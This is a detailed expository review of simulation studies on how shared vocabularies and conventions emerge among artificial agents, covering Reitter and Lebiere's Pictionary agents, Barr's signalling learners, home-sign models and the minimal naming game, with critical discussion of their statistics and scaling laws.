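Each agent starts with a network of associations between concepts and drawings. To get a realistic spread of strong and weak associations, Reitter and Lebiere counted how often pairs of nouns such as "market" and "plunge" appeared in the same sentence in the Wall Street Journal. They then sampled the strengths at random from the resulting distribution, so the individual associations are not realistic. For example, the simulated "hospital" has no special tie to ambulances.

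If all agents had identical networks, they would tend to choose the same drawings and would hardly need conventions. If the networks had nothing in common, a guesser could make nothing of an unfamiliar drawing. The model therefore mixes a common strength with an individual one:

agent's link = (1 − *n*) × common link + *n* × individual link

In the first two simulations, *n* is 0.2, so a link with a common strength of 3 and an individual strength of 1 has a strength of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

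This makes the agents more alike than "20% individual" may suggest. If the common and individual strengths are independent and vary equally, the correlation between two agents' links is

(1 − *n*)² / ((1 − *n*)² + *n*²)

which is 0.94 for *n* = 0.2. Two agents that have never met therefore already have very similar associations, and a stranger can often guess what a drawing means, much as human players could.

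### Drawing and guessing

An agent that has to draw a concept proceeds as follows:

1. It looks in memory for a mapping from the concept to three drawings.
2. If it finds one, it checks which concept those drawings bring to mind. If the answer is the concept it started from, it uses them. Otherwise it tries another mapping.
3. If no mapping passes the check, it picks the three drawings that the concept activates most strongly.
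4. It draws them and stores the mapping, strengthening it several times in the process.

The guesser roughly reverses this process. It looks for a mapping that contains the three drawings, then checks whether the concept in that mapping leads back to the same drawings. If so, it guesses that concept. If not, or if it finds no such mapping, it guesses the concept that the drawings activate most strongly. It then stores its guess as a mapping, whether or not the guess was right, but strengthens that mapping less than a drawer would.

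Reitter and Lebiere illustrate this with two exchanges. In the first, the drawer has to convey concept A but has no mapping for it, so it follows its associations and draws 1, 2 and 3. The guesser has no mapping for these drawings either, and its associations lead to concept B. The guess is wrong, but neither agent knows. The drawer stores A–123 and the guesser stores B–123.

In the second exchange, the same drawer has to convey B. It already has the mapping B–345, which passes the check, so it draws 3, 4 and 5. The guesser again follows its associations to B, this time correctly. It then retrieves its old mapping, B–123, and finds that 345 points to B more strongly than 123 does, so it stores B–345.

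The guesser now has two forms for B (synonymy). B–345 is newer, so its activation will usually be higher, and if the agent keeps choosing it, the activation of B–123 falls. Noise, or frequent past use of B–123, can keep the older mapping more active for a while.

The drawer's check limits homonymy. If the agent later has to draw concept C and retrieves drawings 3, 4 and 5, it checks what they mean, retrieves B, and looks for other drawings. But it can only check its own memory, and a partner may have linked different drawings to B.

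These rules act as a weak substitute for feedback. An agent assumes that each concept has one set of drawings and each set has one concept, so a clash between two mappings suggests that one of them is wrong, but doesn't reveal the right answer. If the drawer draws 123 for A again, the guesser may reject its stored B–123 because B now leads to 345. It then falls back on its associations, which led it from 123 to B in the first place, so it may well repeat the mistake.

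Decay alone is unlikely to explain why Reitter and Lebiere's agents did better. In Bachwerk and Vogel's study of closed groups, mappings also decayed, but agents still understood each other less when they mixed more freely. Reitter and Lebiere's agents also check for conflicts and begin with similar associations, and either could explain the better result.

### Both arrangements converge

The first simulation used the same schedule as the human players, seven rounds of six games, and agents in communities changed partners after each round. Each game had 16 concepts, so two agents in a community had 96 exchanges before changing partners, about half as many as in the workbench.

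Accuracy improved in both fixed pairs and communities. In Reitter and Lebiere's statistical model, it rose with each round and each game, but the gains shrank. If the rounds are numbered from one, an extra game raised accuracy by about 1.5% in the first round and by almost nothing in the fourth. Fixed pairs levelled off sooner than communities (p < 0.05).

Accuracy in the communities fell when players first changed partners, after the sixth game. Until then, each player had kept the same partner, as in the fixed pairs, so this drop shows that conventions formed by a fixed pair over six games work less well with new partners. The fall means that different pairs had settled on different drawings for the same concept.

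The later falls were smaller, especially from the third round on. Agents in a community had a new partner every round, so the first game of each round tested how well they understood a stranger. The smaller falls mean that agents increasingly understood partners they had never met, as we would expect if mappings were spreading through the community. The fixed pairs never met anyone new, so the simulation doesn't show how they would have done with strangers after 42 games.

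Reitter and Lebiere found no main effect of the arrangement on accuracy (p = 0.45). This differs from the workbench, where fixed pairs understood each other better, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. A p value of 0.45 means only that the data don't show a clear difference between the arrangements, not that they are equally good. The gap between the arrangements also changed from round to round. In a model that allows for such a change, the main effect is the gap at whichever round is coded as zero, and Reitter and Lebiere don't say which one that was. Their graph suggests that accuracy levelled off at different heights in the two arrangements, but the statistical analysis did not confirm this. They suspect that the random order of the concepts was responsible.

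They also don't count the agents' mappings. Their agents could have larger lexicons when partners rotate, as in the workbench, and still do well because they rarely retrieve the older mappings.

### Why people did better

Human players' accuracy rose from about 70% to about 95%. The simulated players started and finished lower, with average accuracies between roughly 60% and 85%.

One reason is that people draw what sets a concept apart, while the agents draw whatever they associate with it most strongly. In Reitter and Lebiere's example, drawings of a head and a cinema screen fit Robert De Niro well, but they fit Brad Pitt just as well. A person who knows both actors are on the list will add something that only De Niro has. The agents check whether a set of drawings already means something else to them, but they don't search for the most distinctive set.

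The list also helped people because its concepts fell into categories, such as actors and buildings. A player could work out the category first and then choose within it. The agents' random associations had no such categories. People could also notice how quickly their partner guessed, a weak clue to success that the agents lacked.

Reitter and Lebiere did not tune the model to match the human accuracies. They claim only a similar pattern, in which accuracy rises quickly, falls after the first changes of partner, and then recovers. Even this similarity is imperfect, because people made most of their gains in the first round. In *How groups develop a specialized domain vocabulary*, Reitter and Lebiere (2011) acknowledge that their model fails to explain several features of the human results.

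A more serious limitation for comparing fixed pairs with communities is that the agents always use exactly three drawings. They can replace one set with another but can't simplify a drawing, so the model can't explain why outsiders found the late drawings of human communities easier to read than those of fixed pairs.

### When agents stop taking turns

In the second simulation, Reitter and Lebiere stopped agents from swapping roles after every concept, so one agent kept drawing while the other kept guessing. They ran the experiment 100 times. Fixed pairs were more accurate than they had been when agents swapped roles, but communities were less accurate.

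Fixed pairs probably benefit because only one agent's drawings matter. The drawer has no reason to change a mapping that passes its own check, so the guesser sees a consistent set of drawings and can gradually learn it. When both agents draw, each strengthens its own mappings more than its partner's, and the two sets compete.

In a community, different agents start out with different drawings for the same concept. An agent can pass a drawing from one partner to another only if it both guesses and draws. Suppose agent 1 draws 123 for "hospital" and agent 3 draws 345. If agent 2 only guesses, it may learn both drawings, but it can't pass agent 1's on to agent 3. If it also draws, it can use 123 with agent 3, which may then adopt it.

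Reitter and Lebiere conclude that two-way communication is essential for a community to form a common language. Their result shows that communities did worse without frequent role alternation, but it doesn't show that they needed it to reach any agreement at all.

Over seven rounds, every agent in a community plays with all seven others. If roles were permanent, two drawers would eventually have to play each other, which is impossible. Agents must therefore have changed roles, but the paper doesn't say when. The simulation may actually compare frequent role changes with rare ones.

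The result for fixed pairs does not match people either. Reitter and Lebiere compare it with a 2007 Pictionary experiment by Garrod and colleagues, in which some pairs swapped roles and others kept the same drawer. They say that fixed pairs benefited from one-way communication in both cases. But by their own account, the human pairs that swapped roles were slightly more accurate, significantly so in the last two of six rounds. Those players also received feedback on their guesses, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable. Still, the experiment doesn't support the claim that one-way communication helps a fixed pair, and it can't show what happens in communities because it included only pairs.

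### Less knowledge in common

The third simulation varied *n*, the individual share of each agent's associations, from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy in the seventh round fell as *n* rose, but Reitter and Lebiere judge that fixed pairs and communities both performed reasonably well up to about 0.3. Above that, agents still formed their first mappings but then improved little or levelled off at a lower accuracy, possibly because seven rounds were too few.

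By the formula above, *n* = 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84 between two agents' associations, and even at *n* = 0.5 the correlation is 0.50. The simulation shows that the agents can tolerate moderate differences. It includes no agents whose associations have nothing in common, a case that would be closer to agents exchanging arbitrary sounds.

The pattern of associations matters as well as the overlap. *How groups develop a specialized domain vocabulary* reports another simulation in which communities converged better when association strengths followed a power law, with a few very strong links and mostly weak ones, as in the newspaper text. This probably helps because a very strong link stays among the strongest even when associations vary somewhat between agents, so two agents are likely to think of the same drawing. If many links were about equally strong, small differences would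 lead the agents to different drawings.

### Adding feedback

The 2011 paper also tested telling agents whether a guess was right, and found that this feedback improved convergence. Reitter and Lebiere suspect that people who aren't told look for subtle signs of success and use these to decide which words to keep.

Feedback has a smaller role in this model than Bachwerk and Vogel gave it, because agents without feedback still converge, though less well. The model fits better with the three requirements that Spike and colleagues proposed. Agents pass on information about what forms refer to, their checks counter ambiguity, and decay removes old information. This works without a report of success, although the agents' shared associations make the task much easier.

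Feedback may affect people differently. In an experiment reported in *How to Create Shared Symbols*, Fay and colleagues found that matching a partner's behaviour mainly made communication more successful, while feedback from the partner mainly made the signs more efficient. The agents could not have shown this second effect, because they use three drawings for every message. Their feedback also tells them only whether the final guess was correct, whereas a human partner can react while the drawing is still in progress.

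### Larger networks and strangers

A community of eight in which everyone meets everyone is unusual. Most people talk regularly to only a small part of their community. In their 2010 paper, Reitter and Lebiere placed the same kind of agent in four types of network:

- In a grid, every agent has the same number of neighbours, in a regular pattern.
- In a random network, links connect agents by chance.
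- In a tree, each agent has one neighbour above it and several below, as in a chain of command.
- In a small-world network, most agents have few neighbours and a few have very many, so any two agents are only a few steps apart.

Reitter and Lebiere expected small-world networks, a structure common in human groups, to do best. They wondered whether human memory and social networks had evolved to suit each other.

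The first test used 85 agents with about five neighbours each. In each of 35 rounds, every agent played one game of 16 concepts with one neighbour, then moved on to the next. Agents therefore changed partners every 16 exchanges instead of every 96, but they returned to the same neighbours several times. Neighbours understood each other better over time in all four networks, and Reitter and Lebiere found no difference between the networks in how fast they improved. Average accuracy was 77%.

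They then ran a larger version with 512 agents, each with about six neighbours, and tested randomly chosen pairs after every round. Only about 1% of these pairs would have been neighbours, so almost all were strangers. Strangers' accuracy improved in the grids, random networks and small-world networks, ranging from roughly 60% to 70%. The conventions agents formed with a few neighbours therefore helped them with agents they had never met. But much of the strangers' success must come from the associations they shared, since they already did fairly well in the early rounds.

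In trees, the improvement among strangers was not statistically significant, and it was slower than in small-world networks (p < 0.05). A tree of 512 agents has 511 links, so the average agent has just under two neighbours. With five branches below each agent, about four-fifths of the agents are at the bottom and have only one neighbour, so they keep the same partner throughout, although that partner also plays with others. The slow spread may therefore come from having so few partners rather than from the tree shape, as Reitter and Lebiere point out.

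Small-world networks had no advantage over grids or random networks. Reitter and Lebiere call the results preliminary but conclude that they fit a general-purpose memory better than one adapted to a particular kind of society. Danovski and Brede found partly similar results with a different model in *On the evolutionary language game in structured and adaptive populations*. Small-world features made their agents converge faster, but the shape of the network did not affect how efficiently the agents communicated in the end.

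The idea that memory suits social structure found more support in another task. In Reitter and Lebiere's *Social Cognition*, agents with human-like memory had to store and share facts in a foraging game. Groups in small-world networks did best at typical human rates of forgetting if agents limited what they passed on. Without this filter, agents did better if they forgot faster. But the foraging environment changed, so old facts became wrong, whereas an old convention still works as long as others use it.

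## Signalling agents with short memories and few or many neighbours

Most agents in Reitter and Lebiere's trees had only one neighbour, and conventions spread slowly. In 2004, Barr had already studied more systematically how the choice of partners affects a community. Some of Barr's agents talked to only a few neighbours, while others could meet anyone in a population of 10,000.

### The common knowledge question

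Barr asked whether a community needs common knowledge to share conventions. David Hume had argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

In Lewis's account, common knowledge explains how people coordinate with strangers. Nobody can meet the whole community, but someone who has often seen a practice work can assume that others have seen it work too. Common knowledge also helps a convention survive encounters with people who don't follow it. Suppose you know that everyone in your town says "ba" for rain, but you have spent the day with a neighbour who says "ku". You should still say "ba" to the next person. Barr's agents would say "ku", because they have no concept of a community and repeat what has just worked.

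Earlier simulations had produced conventions without common knowledge, but Barr considered them a weak test. Many had 30 agents or fewer, so agents could learn about everyone from direct experience. In some, agents kept a lifelong record of how well each word had worked, which comes close to knowing how common the word is in the population. Barr therefore used larger populations and limited what agents could remember and whom they could meet.

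### Two learning rules

Barr's game has four meanings and four forms, which allow 24 perfect codes. In each epoch, the program pairs off the agents, and one member of each pair signals all four meanings to the other in random order. With random pairing, agents are therefore re-paired after only four exchanges. Both agents find out whether each guess was right, but after a wrong guess the hearer doesn't learn what the speaker meant.

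Barr's reinforcement learners are small neural networks. Each form is in effect an arrow on a flat surface, and the four meanings are points above, below, left and right of the centre. The speaker picks the form whose arrow points most directly towards the meaning, and the hearer picks the meaning closest to the arrow's tip. After a success, the agents move that arrow 76% of the way towards the meaning. For example, an arrow at (0.6, 0.8) that has just conveyed the meaning at (1, 0) moves to (0.904, 0.192). They also push the other three arrows away from the meaning by 16% of their distance from it. After a failure, they push the arrow they used away by 16% and move the others closer by 16%. The program then rescales the arrows.

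Stay–Switch learners always have exactly one form for each meaning, so their lexicons hold four mappings, with no synonymy or homonymy. After a success, the agent keeps its mappings. After a failure, it may give up the mapping it used, with a probability equal to the share of that mapping's remembered uses that failed. If it does, the form swaps meanings with the agent's worst-performing form, and the agent clears its memory of both.

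Suppose an agent links "ba" to rain, "ku" to sun, "mi" to wind and "lo" to snow, and remembers the last two uses of each. It says "ba" for rain, and the hearer guesses wrong. One of the two previous uses of "ba" also failed, so the agent switches with probability 1/2. If it switches and "mi" has the worst record, "ba" means wind and "mi" means rain, while "ku" and "lo" keep their meanings. The old mappings are gone, so they can't compete with the new ones as they did in the workbench.

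### Meeting anyone

Barr first let every agent meet every other with equal probability. The reinforcement learners converged on a single code in all 100 runs at each population size. With 10,000 agents, they needed an average of 178 epochs, only 86 more than with 100 agents.

In 178 epochs, an agent can meet at most 178 others, or just under 2% of the population. Almost all pairs of agents had therefore never met when the population converged, yet they understood each other perfectly. Unlike the simulated Pictionary players, these agents had no pictures or shared associations to help them.

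Spike and colleagues contrast Barr's slow growth with their own models, in which the number of interactions roughly doubled whenever the population did. The two results are closer than this contrast suggests, because Barr counts epochs, and an epoch in a larger population contains more interactions. A population of 100 needed about 92 epochs of 50 pairings, or 4,600 pairings in total. A population of 10,000 needed about 178 epochs of 5,000 pairings, or 890,000 in total, which is about 193 times as many pairings for a population 100 times as large.

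The learning rates of 76% and 16% are the best Barr found in a search with populations of 100. At 72% of the settings searched, none of the ten runs converged within 10,000 epochs. So reinforcement learners can agree in very large populations, but at many settings they fail to agree even in small ones.

Stay–Switch learners did much worse with random partners. Barr gave them memories of 1 to 10, 500 or 1,000 uses. Populations of 100 converged fastest with a memory of two and never converged with a memory of 500 or 1,000. Populations of 500 converged only with a memory of two, taking 867 epochs on average. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 never converged.

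Barr attributes the advantage of a short memory to how quickly the population changes. Early on, agents keep changing their codes, so old successes and failures are a poor guide to the next partner's code. Suppose an agent's mapping has always worked until the agents around it adopt a different code. An agent with a memory of two switches by the third failure at the latest, while one with a record of 500 uses without a failure has about an even chance of keeping the mapping through 26 failures.

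Limited memory also helps agents in other models. Spike and colleagues ran a simpler kind of reinforcement learning 10,000 times with ten agents, five meanings and five signals. No run reached a perfect code when agents remembered everything, but agents reliably reached one when they could store only 35 experiences. When they could store far fewer than 25, they could no longer hold a stable code. Barrett and Zollman, in *The role of forgetting in the evolution and learning of language* (2009), tested three learning strategies with forgetting, and all three made a perfect code more likely. Without forgetting, past partial successes can keep reinforcing a poor code.

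### Can conventions do without common knowledge?

Barr concludes that communities can form conventions without common knowledge and that trying to acquire it might even hinder them. The simulations support the first claim well. The agents share a fixed set of forms and meanings and learn at the same rate, but they have no beliefs about what other agents know. Spike and colleagues agree that none of the models they compared requires global knowledge beyond an agreed set of meanings and signals.

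The evidence for the second claim is weaker. A long memory holds an agent's own successes and failures, whereas common knowledge is knowledge about what others know, a distinction Barr also insists on. Long memories harm Stay–Switch learners because the rule gives old failures as much weight as recent ones. An agent that gave old experiences less weight, like the simulated Pictionary players, might have a long memory without this problem. Because none of Barr's agents have common knowledge, the simulations can't show whether it would help or harm them.

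Lewis made common knowledge part of the definition of a convention, so a defender of Lewis could reply that the agents have only a shared habit. But that definition may be too demanding for people too. Moore (2012), in *Imitation and conventional communication*, points out that infants must take part in conventions before they can learn to use even simple words. Moore argues that infants could learn these conventions by imitation and that accounts like Lewis's overstate the requirements.

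Barr accepts that people know things about their community. Experiments have found that people estimate fairly well what others around them know, although their estimates lean towards their own knowledge. Barr suggests that Lewis may have had the order backwards, and that people come to see themselves as a community because they notice that they share practices.

### Neighbourhoods of 3 to 27 partners

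Barr then scattered 1,000 agents over a plane and made them more likely to choose nearby partners. Six versions differed in how quickly this likelihood fell with distance. Over 100 epochs, a typical agent met 3, 5, 9, 14, 20 or 27 different partners, depending on the version. The neighbourhoods overlapped, so a convention could spread across the plane. Barr ran each version 100 times with each learning rule and stopped each run after 1,000 epochs.

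| | Stay–Switch | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best neighbourhood size | 9 partners | 27 partners |
| Runs that converged at that size | 85% | 40% |
| Average epochs needed at that size | 280 | 302 |
| Runs that converged at a contrasting size | 44% with 27 partners | 0% with 3 partners |
| Runs that converged with random pairing, 1,000 agents | 0% | 100% |

More partners helped the reinforcement learners, whereas Stay–Switch learners did worse once they had more than nine. At 27 partners, the two rules did about equally well (44% and 40%, a difference too small to be reliable with 100 runs of each). The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the reinforcement learners, because Barr reused learning rates chosen for random pairing, and other rates might have suited small neighbourhoods better.

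None of the versions had fixed pairs, but we can work out what would happen with them. Each pair that reached a perfect code would have one of 24 possible codes, and two of these picked at random agree on one meaning in four on average. Agents from different pairs would therefore understand each other 25% of the time, the same as by guessing.

### Why the two rules differ

Barr suggests that Stay–Switch learners need to meet the same partners repeatedly so that enough of them can settle on one code. In a population of 1,000 with random pairing, an agent that switches to suit one partner probably won't meet that partner again for a long time, and its next partner may well use another code. An agent with nine partners soon meets the same ones again. Many of these partners also talk to each other, so a small group can agree on a code, and agents at the group's edge then do better by adopting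 it.

Another of Barr's results fits this explanation. With 27 partners, Stay–Switch populations still had an average of 12 codes after 1,000 epochs, counting only codes that more than 1% of agents used. If this average includes the 44% of runs that had converged on one code, the remaining runs must have averaged about 21 of the 24 codes. Agents in those runs had hardly begun to agree, as we would expect if no group had grown large enough to attract others.

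Barr is less sure why reinforcement learners cope so well with random partners. One possibility is that their lexicons can change gradually. A Stay–Switch learner always has one of 24 codes, but a reinforcement learner can shift an arrow slightly, so it may respond to a small lead for one code even if every partner is new. In a small neighbourhood, the same sensitivity would make it adopt whichever code is common nearby. Once a group agrees, its members succeed with each other and have little reason to change.

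Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found much the same with another kind of reinforcement learner. In the simplest version, agents choose among names for one object. Each name has a weight, and the probability of choosing a name is proportional to the square of its weight. If two names have weights of 3 and 1, an agent therefore chooses the first 90% of the time. When the speaker uses a name, both speaker and hearer increase its weight by 1.

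These learners soon agreed on one name when any two of the 100,000 could meet. On a square grid, they formed patches with different names, and the patches then almost stopped changing. Lipowska and Lipowski also tried random networks. Agents with an average of ten neighbours agreed on one name, but agents with two or three did not.

Ten random neighbours were enough for 100,000 agents, while 27 nearby partners were often too few for 1,000 of Barr's agents. The learning rules differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the location of an agent's partners probably matters as well as their number. Random links connect distant parts of a population, whereas Barr's agents meet only those around them. Spike and colleagues saw a similar pattern in preliminary tests. Small-world networks made little difference to their agents, but most runs on grids ended with several local codes.

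Lipowska and Lipowski could free the stuck patches by occasionally replacing an agent with a newcomer that had no preferences. Their agents' weights only grow, so an old agent's preferences become almost impossible to change. This buildup can't fully explain why Barr's reinforcement learners got stuck, because a single success moves an arrow most of the way to a new position.

### Local dialects

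When Barr's populations failed to agree on one code, they formed dialects, areas in which neighbours used the same code. Smaller neighbourhoods led to more dialects, each of them smaller. Dialects near the corners of the plane lasted longest because they had fewer outsiders around them, and they tended to absorb those in the middle.

Neighbouring dialects were usually similar. Two different codes must disagree about at least two of the four meanings, so agents whose codes differ by a single swap still understand each other half the time. Barr reports that coordination across the whole population was quite high even without a single code, but does not give a separate success rate for agents from distant dialects. An agent could do very well with all its usual partners and still fail with an agent from the far side of the plane.

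### Home signers and their families

Barr's agents choose among many neighbours who also talk to each other, but in some human communities everyone uses the shared signals with the same one person. Richie, Yang and Coppola (2014), in *Modeling the Emergence of Lexicons in Homesign Systems*, studied deaf people in Nicaragua who grew up without a sign language and invented gestures, called home sign, to talk to their hearing families. The relatives use these gestures only with the deaf person and speak Spanish to each other, whereas users of Nicaraguan Sign Language all sign to one another.

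Coppola showed pictures of everyday things to four home signers and nine of their relatives and friends in 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2011, and asked for gestures. A gesture for "cow" might combine horns with milking, so the researchers compared which of these components each person used. The relatives and friends gradually became more like their home signer, but even in 2011 none matched completely. For one mother, the change was equivalent to a rise in component agreement from 92.5% to 96%.

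Nicaragua's deaf community seems to have agreed much faster. It formed in Managua in 1978, and by 1993 it was holding seminars to spread its signs to other towns, so Richie and colleagues infer that its members had agreed on a basic vocabulary within 15 years. This evidence is indirect, and the seminars may have helped to standardise the signs. *Converging evidence* also reports a direct comparison that found more agreement among the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language than in home-sign families. However, the hearing relatives in those families could use Spanish with everyone else, so they had less need to agree than the deaf signers.

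To isolate the effect of who talks to whom, Richie and colleagues simulated five agents in two arrangements. In the home-sign version, one agent talks to the other four, who talk only to it. In the sign-language version, everyone talks to everyone. Each agent has a probability *p* of using a given gesture for a given meaning. The listener already knows what the speaker is talking about, so the model measures agreement on gestures and not understanding. After each exchange, only the listener learns:

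if the speaker used the gesture: new *p* = *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)
if the speaker did not use it: new *p* = 0.99 × *p*

A listener with a *p* of 0.60 thus moves to 0.604 or 0.594. The agents have converged when every agent always uses the gesture or none ever does.

The sign-language version converged in every run, after an average of 260,000 exchanges. The home-sign version converged in 80% of runs within the limit of 2 million exchanges, and those runs took an average of 698,000. Counting the other runs as 2 million raises the average to about 958,000, which is still too low because those runs had not converged by then. Letting agents come to prefer partners who agreed with them made no significant difference.

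The model's learning rule probably accounts for part of this gap. If all agents speak equally often, the home signer is the listener in four-fifths of exchanges and each relative in only a twentieth. In the sign-language version, every agent listens in a fifth of exchanges. The relatives therefore learn very slowly, while the home signer keeps adjusting towards four relatives who haven't agreed with each other.

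Richie and colleagues later tested the prediction with 64 hearing students in 16 groups of four. The students used gestures to describe 25 objects to each other, without learning whether their partner had guessed correctly. In half of the groups, all four members communicated with each other, and in the other half, three members communicated only with the fourth. Understanding rose from about 80% to nearly 100% in both types of group.

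The fully connected groups agreed on their gestures faster per round, but they also had twice as many conversations, because two pairs could talk at once. Per conversation, the groups with a central person agreed faster, the opposite of what the model predicted, though this difference was no longer clear when the researchers left out one unusual group. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that fully connected groups agree faster per conversation.

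Richie and colleagues suggest that the central person can set a standard for the others to follow, whereas a fully connected group has to agree on whose gestures to adopt. The difference in roles may matter too. The students took turns, so the central person listened to half of the descriptions and each of the others to a sixth. That sixth is more than three times the share that each simulated relative would get, which would make it much easier for a central person's gestures to catch on.

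## The naming game: how vocabularies grow and shrink when partners change

In the naming game, agents make up words when they need them and can store any number, so researchers can use it to study how many words a community invents and stores before it agrees on one. Barr's model can't be used for this because its agents choose among four given forms. The artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels introduced the game in the 1990s. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006) reduced it to a few rules simple enough to analyse mathematically in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*.

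### The rules

One exchange in this minimal naming game works as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker names an object. If it has several words for the object, it picks one at random. If it has none, it invents one.
3. If the hearer doesn't have that word for the object, the exchange fails and the hearer adds the word to its lexicon.
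4. If the hearer does have it, the exchange succeeds and both agents delete all their other words for the object.

After a failure, the speaker points to the object, so the hearer always learns the right meaning. This is much better feedback than agents got in the workbench. The supply of new words is so large that agents practically never invent the same word for two objects. Without homonymy, the words for one object have no effect on the words for another, so Baronchelli and colleagues could study a single object. With only one object, an agent's lexicon size is the number of synonyms it has stored.

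### Two agents, then four

An isolated pair settles on a word almost at once. In the first exchange, agent 1 invents "ba". Agent 2 has no words, so the exchange fails and agent 2 stores "ba". In the second exchange, whichever agent speaks can only say "ba", and the other knows it. Each agent has exactly one word from then on.

Suppose agent 1 invents "ba" while talking to agent 2, and agent 3 invents "ku" while talking to agent 4. The four agents then change partners after every exchange.

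| Exchange | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Words stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 says "ba" to 2 | Fails | ba | ba | none | none | 2 |
| 3 says "ku" to 4 | Fails | ba | ba | ku | ku | 4 |
| 1 says "ba" to 3 | Fails | ba | ba | ku, ba | ku | 5 |
| 4 says "ku" to 2 | Fails | ba | ba, ku | ku, ba | ku | 6 |
| 2 says "ba" to 3 | Succeeds | ba | ba | ba | ku | 4 |
| 1 says "ba" to 4 | Fails | ba | ba | ba | ku, ba | 5 |
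| 3 says "ba" to 4 | Succeeds | ba | ba | ba | ba | 4 |

The first change of partners must enlarge the lexicons. Agents 1 and 2 know only "ba" and agents 3 and 4 know only "ku", so both exchanges across the old pairs fail, whoever speaks. The outcome after that depends on chance. In the fifth exchange, agent 2 could just as well have said "ku", which might then have become the shared word.

If the agents had kept their first partners, they would have stored four words in total and never more. The community also ends with four, one per agent, after a peak of six. All four of its agents store the same word, whereas each fixed pair would have settled on a different one. In a stranger test, agents 1 and 3 would therefore fail if they had stayed in fixed pairs, but succeed after the exchanges in the table.

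### Ten thousand agents

The same rise and fall occurs in large populations, where the peak is much higher. Agents start with no words. In its first exchange, each agent is equally likely to be the speaker, which invents a word, or the hearer, which learns one. A population of *N* agents therefore invents about *N*/2 words for the object. These words then spread through failed exchanges, and lexicons keep growing long after invention stops.

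Baronchelli and colleagues found that the total number of stored words peaks at about 0.3 × *N*^1.5, or 0.3 × √*N* per agent. That is about 3 words per agent in a population of 100, 30 in one of 10,000 and 300 in one of a million. The time needed for everyone to agree also grows in proportion to *N*^1.5.

We can see where the square root comes from by asking when the lexicons stop growing. Suppose each agent has *k* of the *N*/2 words in circulation. The chance that a hearer knows the speaker's word is then about *k* divided by *N*/2, or 2*k*/*N*. A failure adds one word. A success removes nearly 2*k* words, because both agents delete all but one. Almost all exchanges fail at this stage, so gains and losses balance when

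1 = (2*k*/*N*) × 2*k*, which gives *k* = √*N*/2

The argument predicts the growth rate correctly, but it gives 50 words per agent for a population of 10,000, while the simulations show about 30. It assumes that words are spread evenly and independently across the lexicons, which isn't quite true.

*Complex system approach to language games* (Baronchelli, Caglioti and colleagues, 2006) reports that among 10,000 agents, vocabulary size peaks after about 620,000 exchanges (124 per agent) and full agreement comes after 1.3 million (260 per agent). Two agents in a fixed pair agree after a single exchange. Nearly all the pairs that end up understanding each other in the large group have never met, as with Barr's 10,000 reinforcement learners.

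Until the transition to agreement, the success rate after *t* exchanges is about 3*t*/*N*². Agents therefore rarely understand each other when their vocabularies are largest, with a success rate of less than 2% for 10,000 agents. Similarly, the agents with rotating partners in the workbench had larger lexicons and understood less. Success then rises steeply over a time proportional to *N*^1.25, so the rise takes up a smaller part of the whole process in larger populations.

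Baronchelli and colleagues also prove that the population always agrees in the end. From any state, one agent could speak twice to each of the others and say the same word every time. Each hearer would learn the word in the first exchange, if it didn't already know it, and would have deleted all its other words by the end of the second. This sequence is very unlikely, but its probability is above zero, so the population is certain to reach agreement, by this route or another, if the game goes on long enough. The proof requires that an agent can reach everyone else, so it doesn't apply to fixed pairs, which keep their separate words permanently.

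### Talking only to neighbours

Agents can also have more than one partner but fewer than 9,999. In *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues placed agents on a line or a grid and let them talk only to their nearest neighbours, two on a line and four on a flat grid.

On a flat grid, agents talk only to their neighbours and soon meet the same ones again, so early exchanges succeed far more often. With 1,024 agents, there are 523,776 possible pairs if anyone can meet anyone, but only about 2,048 on the grid. An early exchange on the grid is therefore about 256 times as likely to bring together two agents that have already talked. Small clusters form in which everyone uses the same word, and agents delete their synonyms before they have collected many. The peak number of words per agent no longer depends on the size of the population. Baronchelli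 (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, shows an agent on a line never holding more than two words at once.

The clusters then merge slowly. Only agents at the border between two clusters hear the other cluster's word. On a line, the border is thin, and about 93% of the time at most one agent there has both words. The border moves back and forth at random, since neither word has an advantage. When two borders meet, the cluster between them disappears. A randomly moving border takes four times as long to cover twice the distance, so a typical cluster's width grows only with the square root of the number of exchanges per agent. On a line, a cluster has to reach a width of *N*, which takes about *N*² exchanges per agent, or *N*³ in total. The width needed on a flat grid is only √*N*, so merging takes about *N* exchanges per agent, or *N*² in total.

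Baronchelli reports that networks with a few long-distance links avoid most of this delay. Each agent still has a limited number of neighbours, so it collects few words, but a word can jump to a distant part of the population. The table shows the effect of making a population a hundred times as large, based on these scaling laws. The last row follows from the rules.

| Who can talk to whom | Peak words per agent | Exchanges per agent until all agree |
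|---|---|---|
| Anyone with anyone | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Neighbours on a flat grid | Unchanged | 100 times as many |
| Neighbours on a line | Unchanged | 10,000 times as many |
| Network with long-distance links | Unchanged | About 6 times as many |
| Fixed pairs | Unchanged, always one | Pairs never all agree |

For regular grids and random pairing, agents with more partners must temporarily store more words, but the population agrees sooner. Barr's reinforcement learners also agreed more readily when they had more partners. This doesn't hold for every kind of learner, though, since Barr's Stay–Switch learners did best with only nine partners.

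### When lexicons don't shrink again

Halfway through the game, agents with changing partners have larger lexicons than agents in fixed pairs. By the end, their lexicons are the same size, because every agent in a connected population ends up with one word.

The larger community lexicons in the workbench might well have been permanent rather than another temporary peak, because success there didn't make agents delete competing words. Baronchelli describes a version of the naming game in which agents delete their other words after a success only with a certain probability. If this probability is above a critical value, the population still ends up with one word. Below it, two words survive indefinitely, and more than two survive if agents delete even less often.

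The hearer's deletions matter more than the speaker's. If only the hearer deletes words after a success, the time to agreement grows with population size at the same rate as when both do, whereas agreement takes much longer if only the speaker deletes them. The speaker therefore doesn't need to find out whether the hearer understood. Baronchelli warns that this probably holds only because the game excludes homonymy. If words could have several meanings, a hearer could recognise a word and still think of the wrong object.

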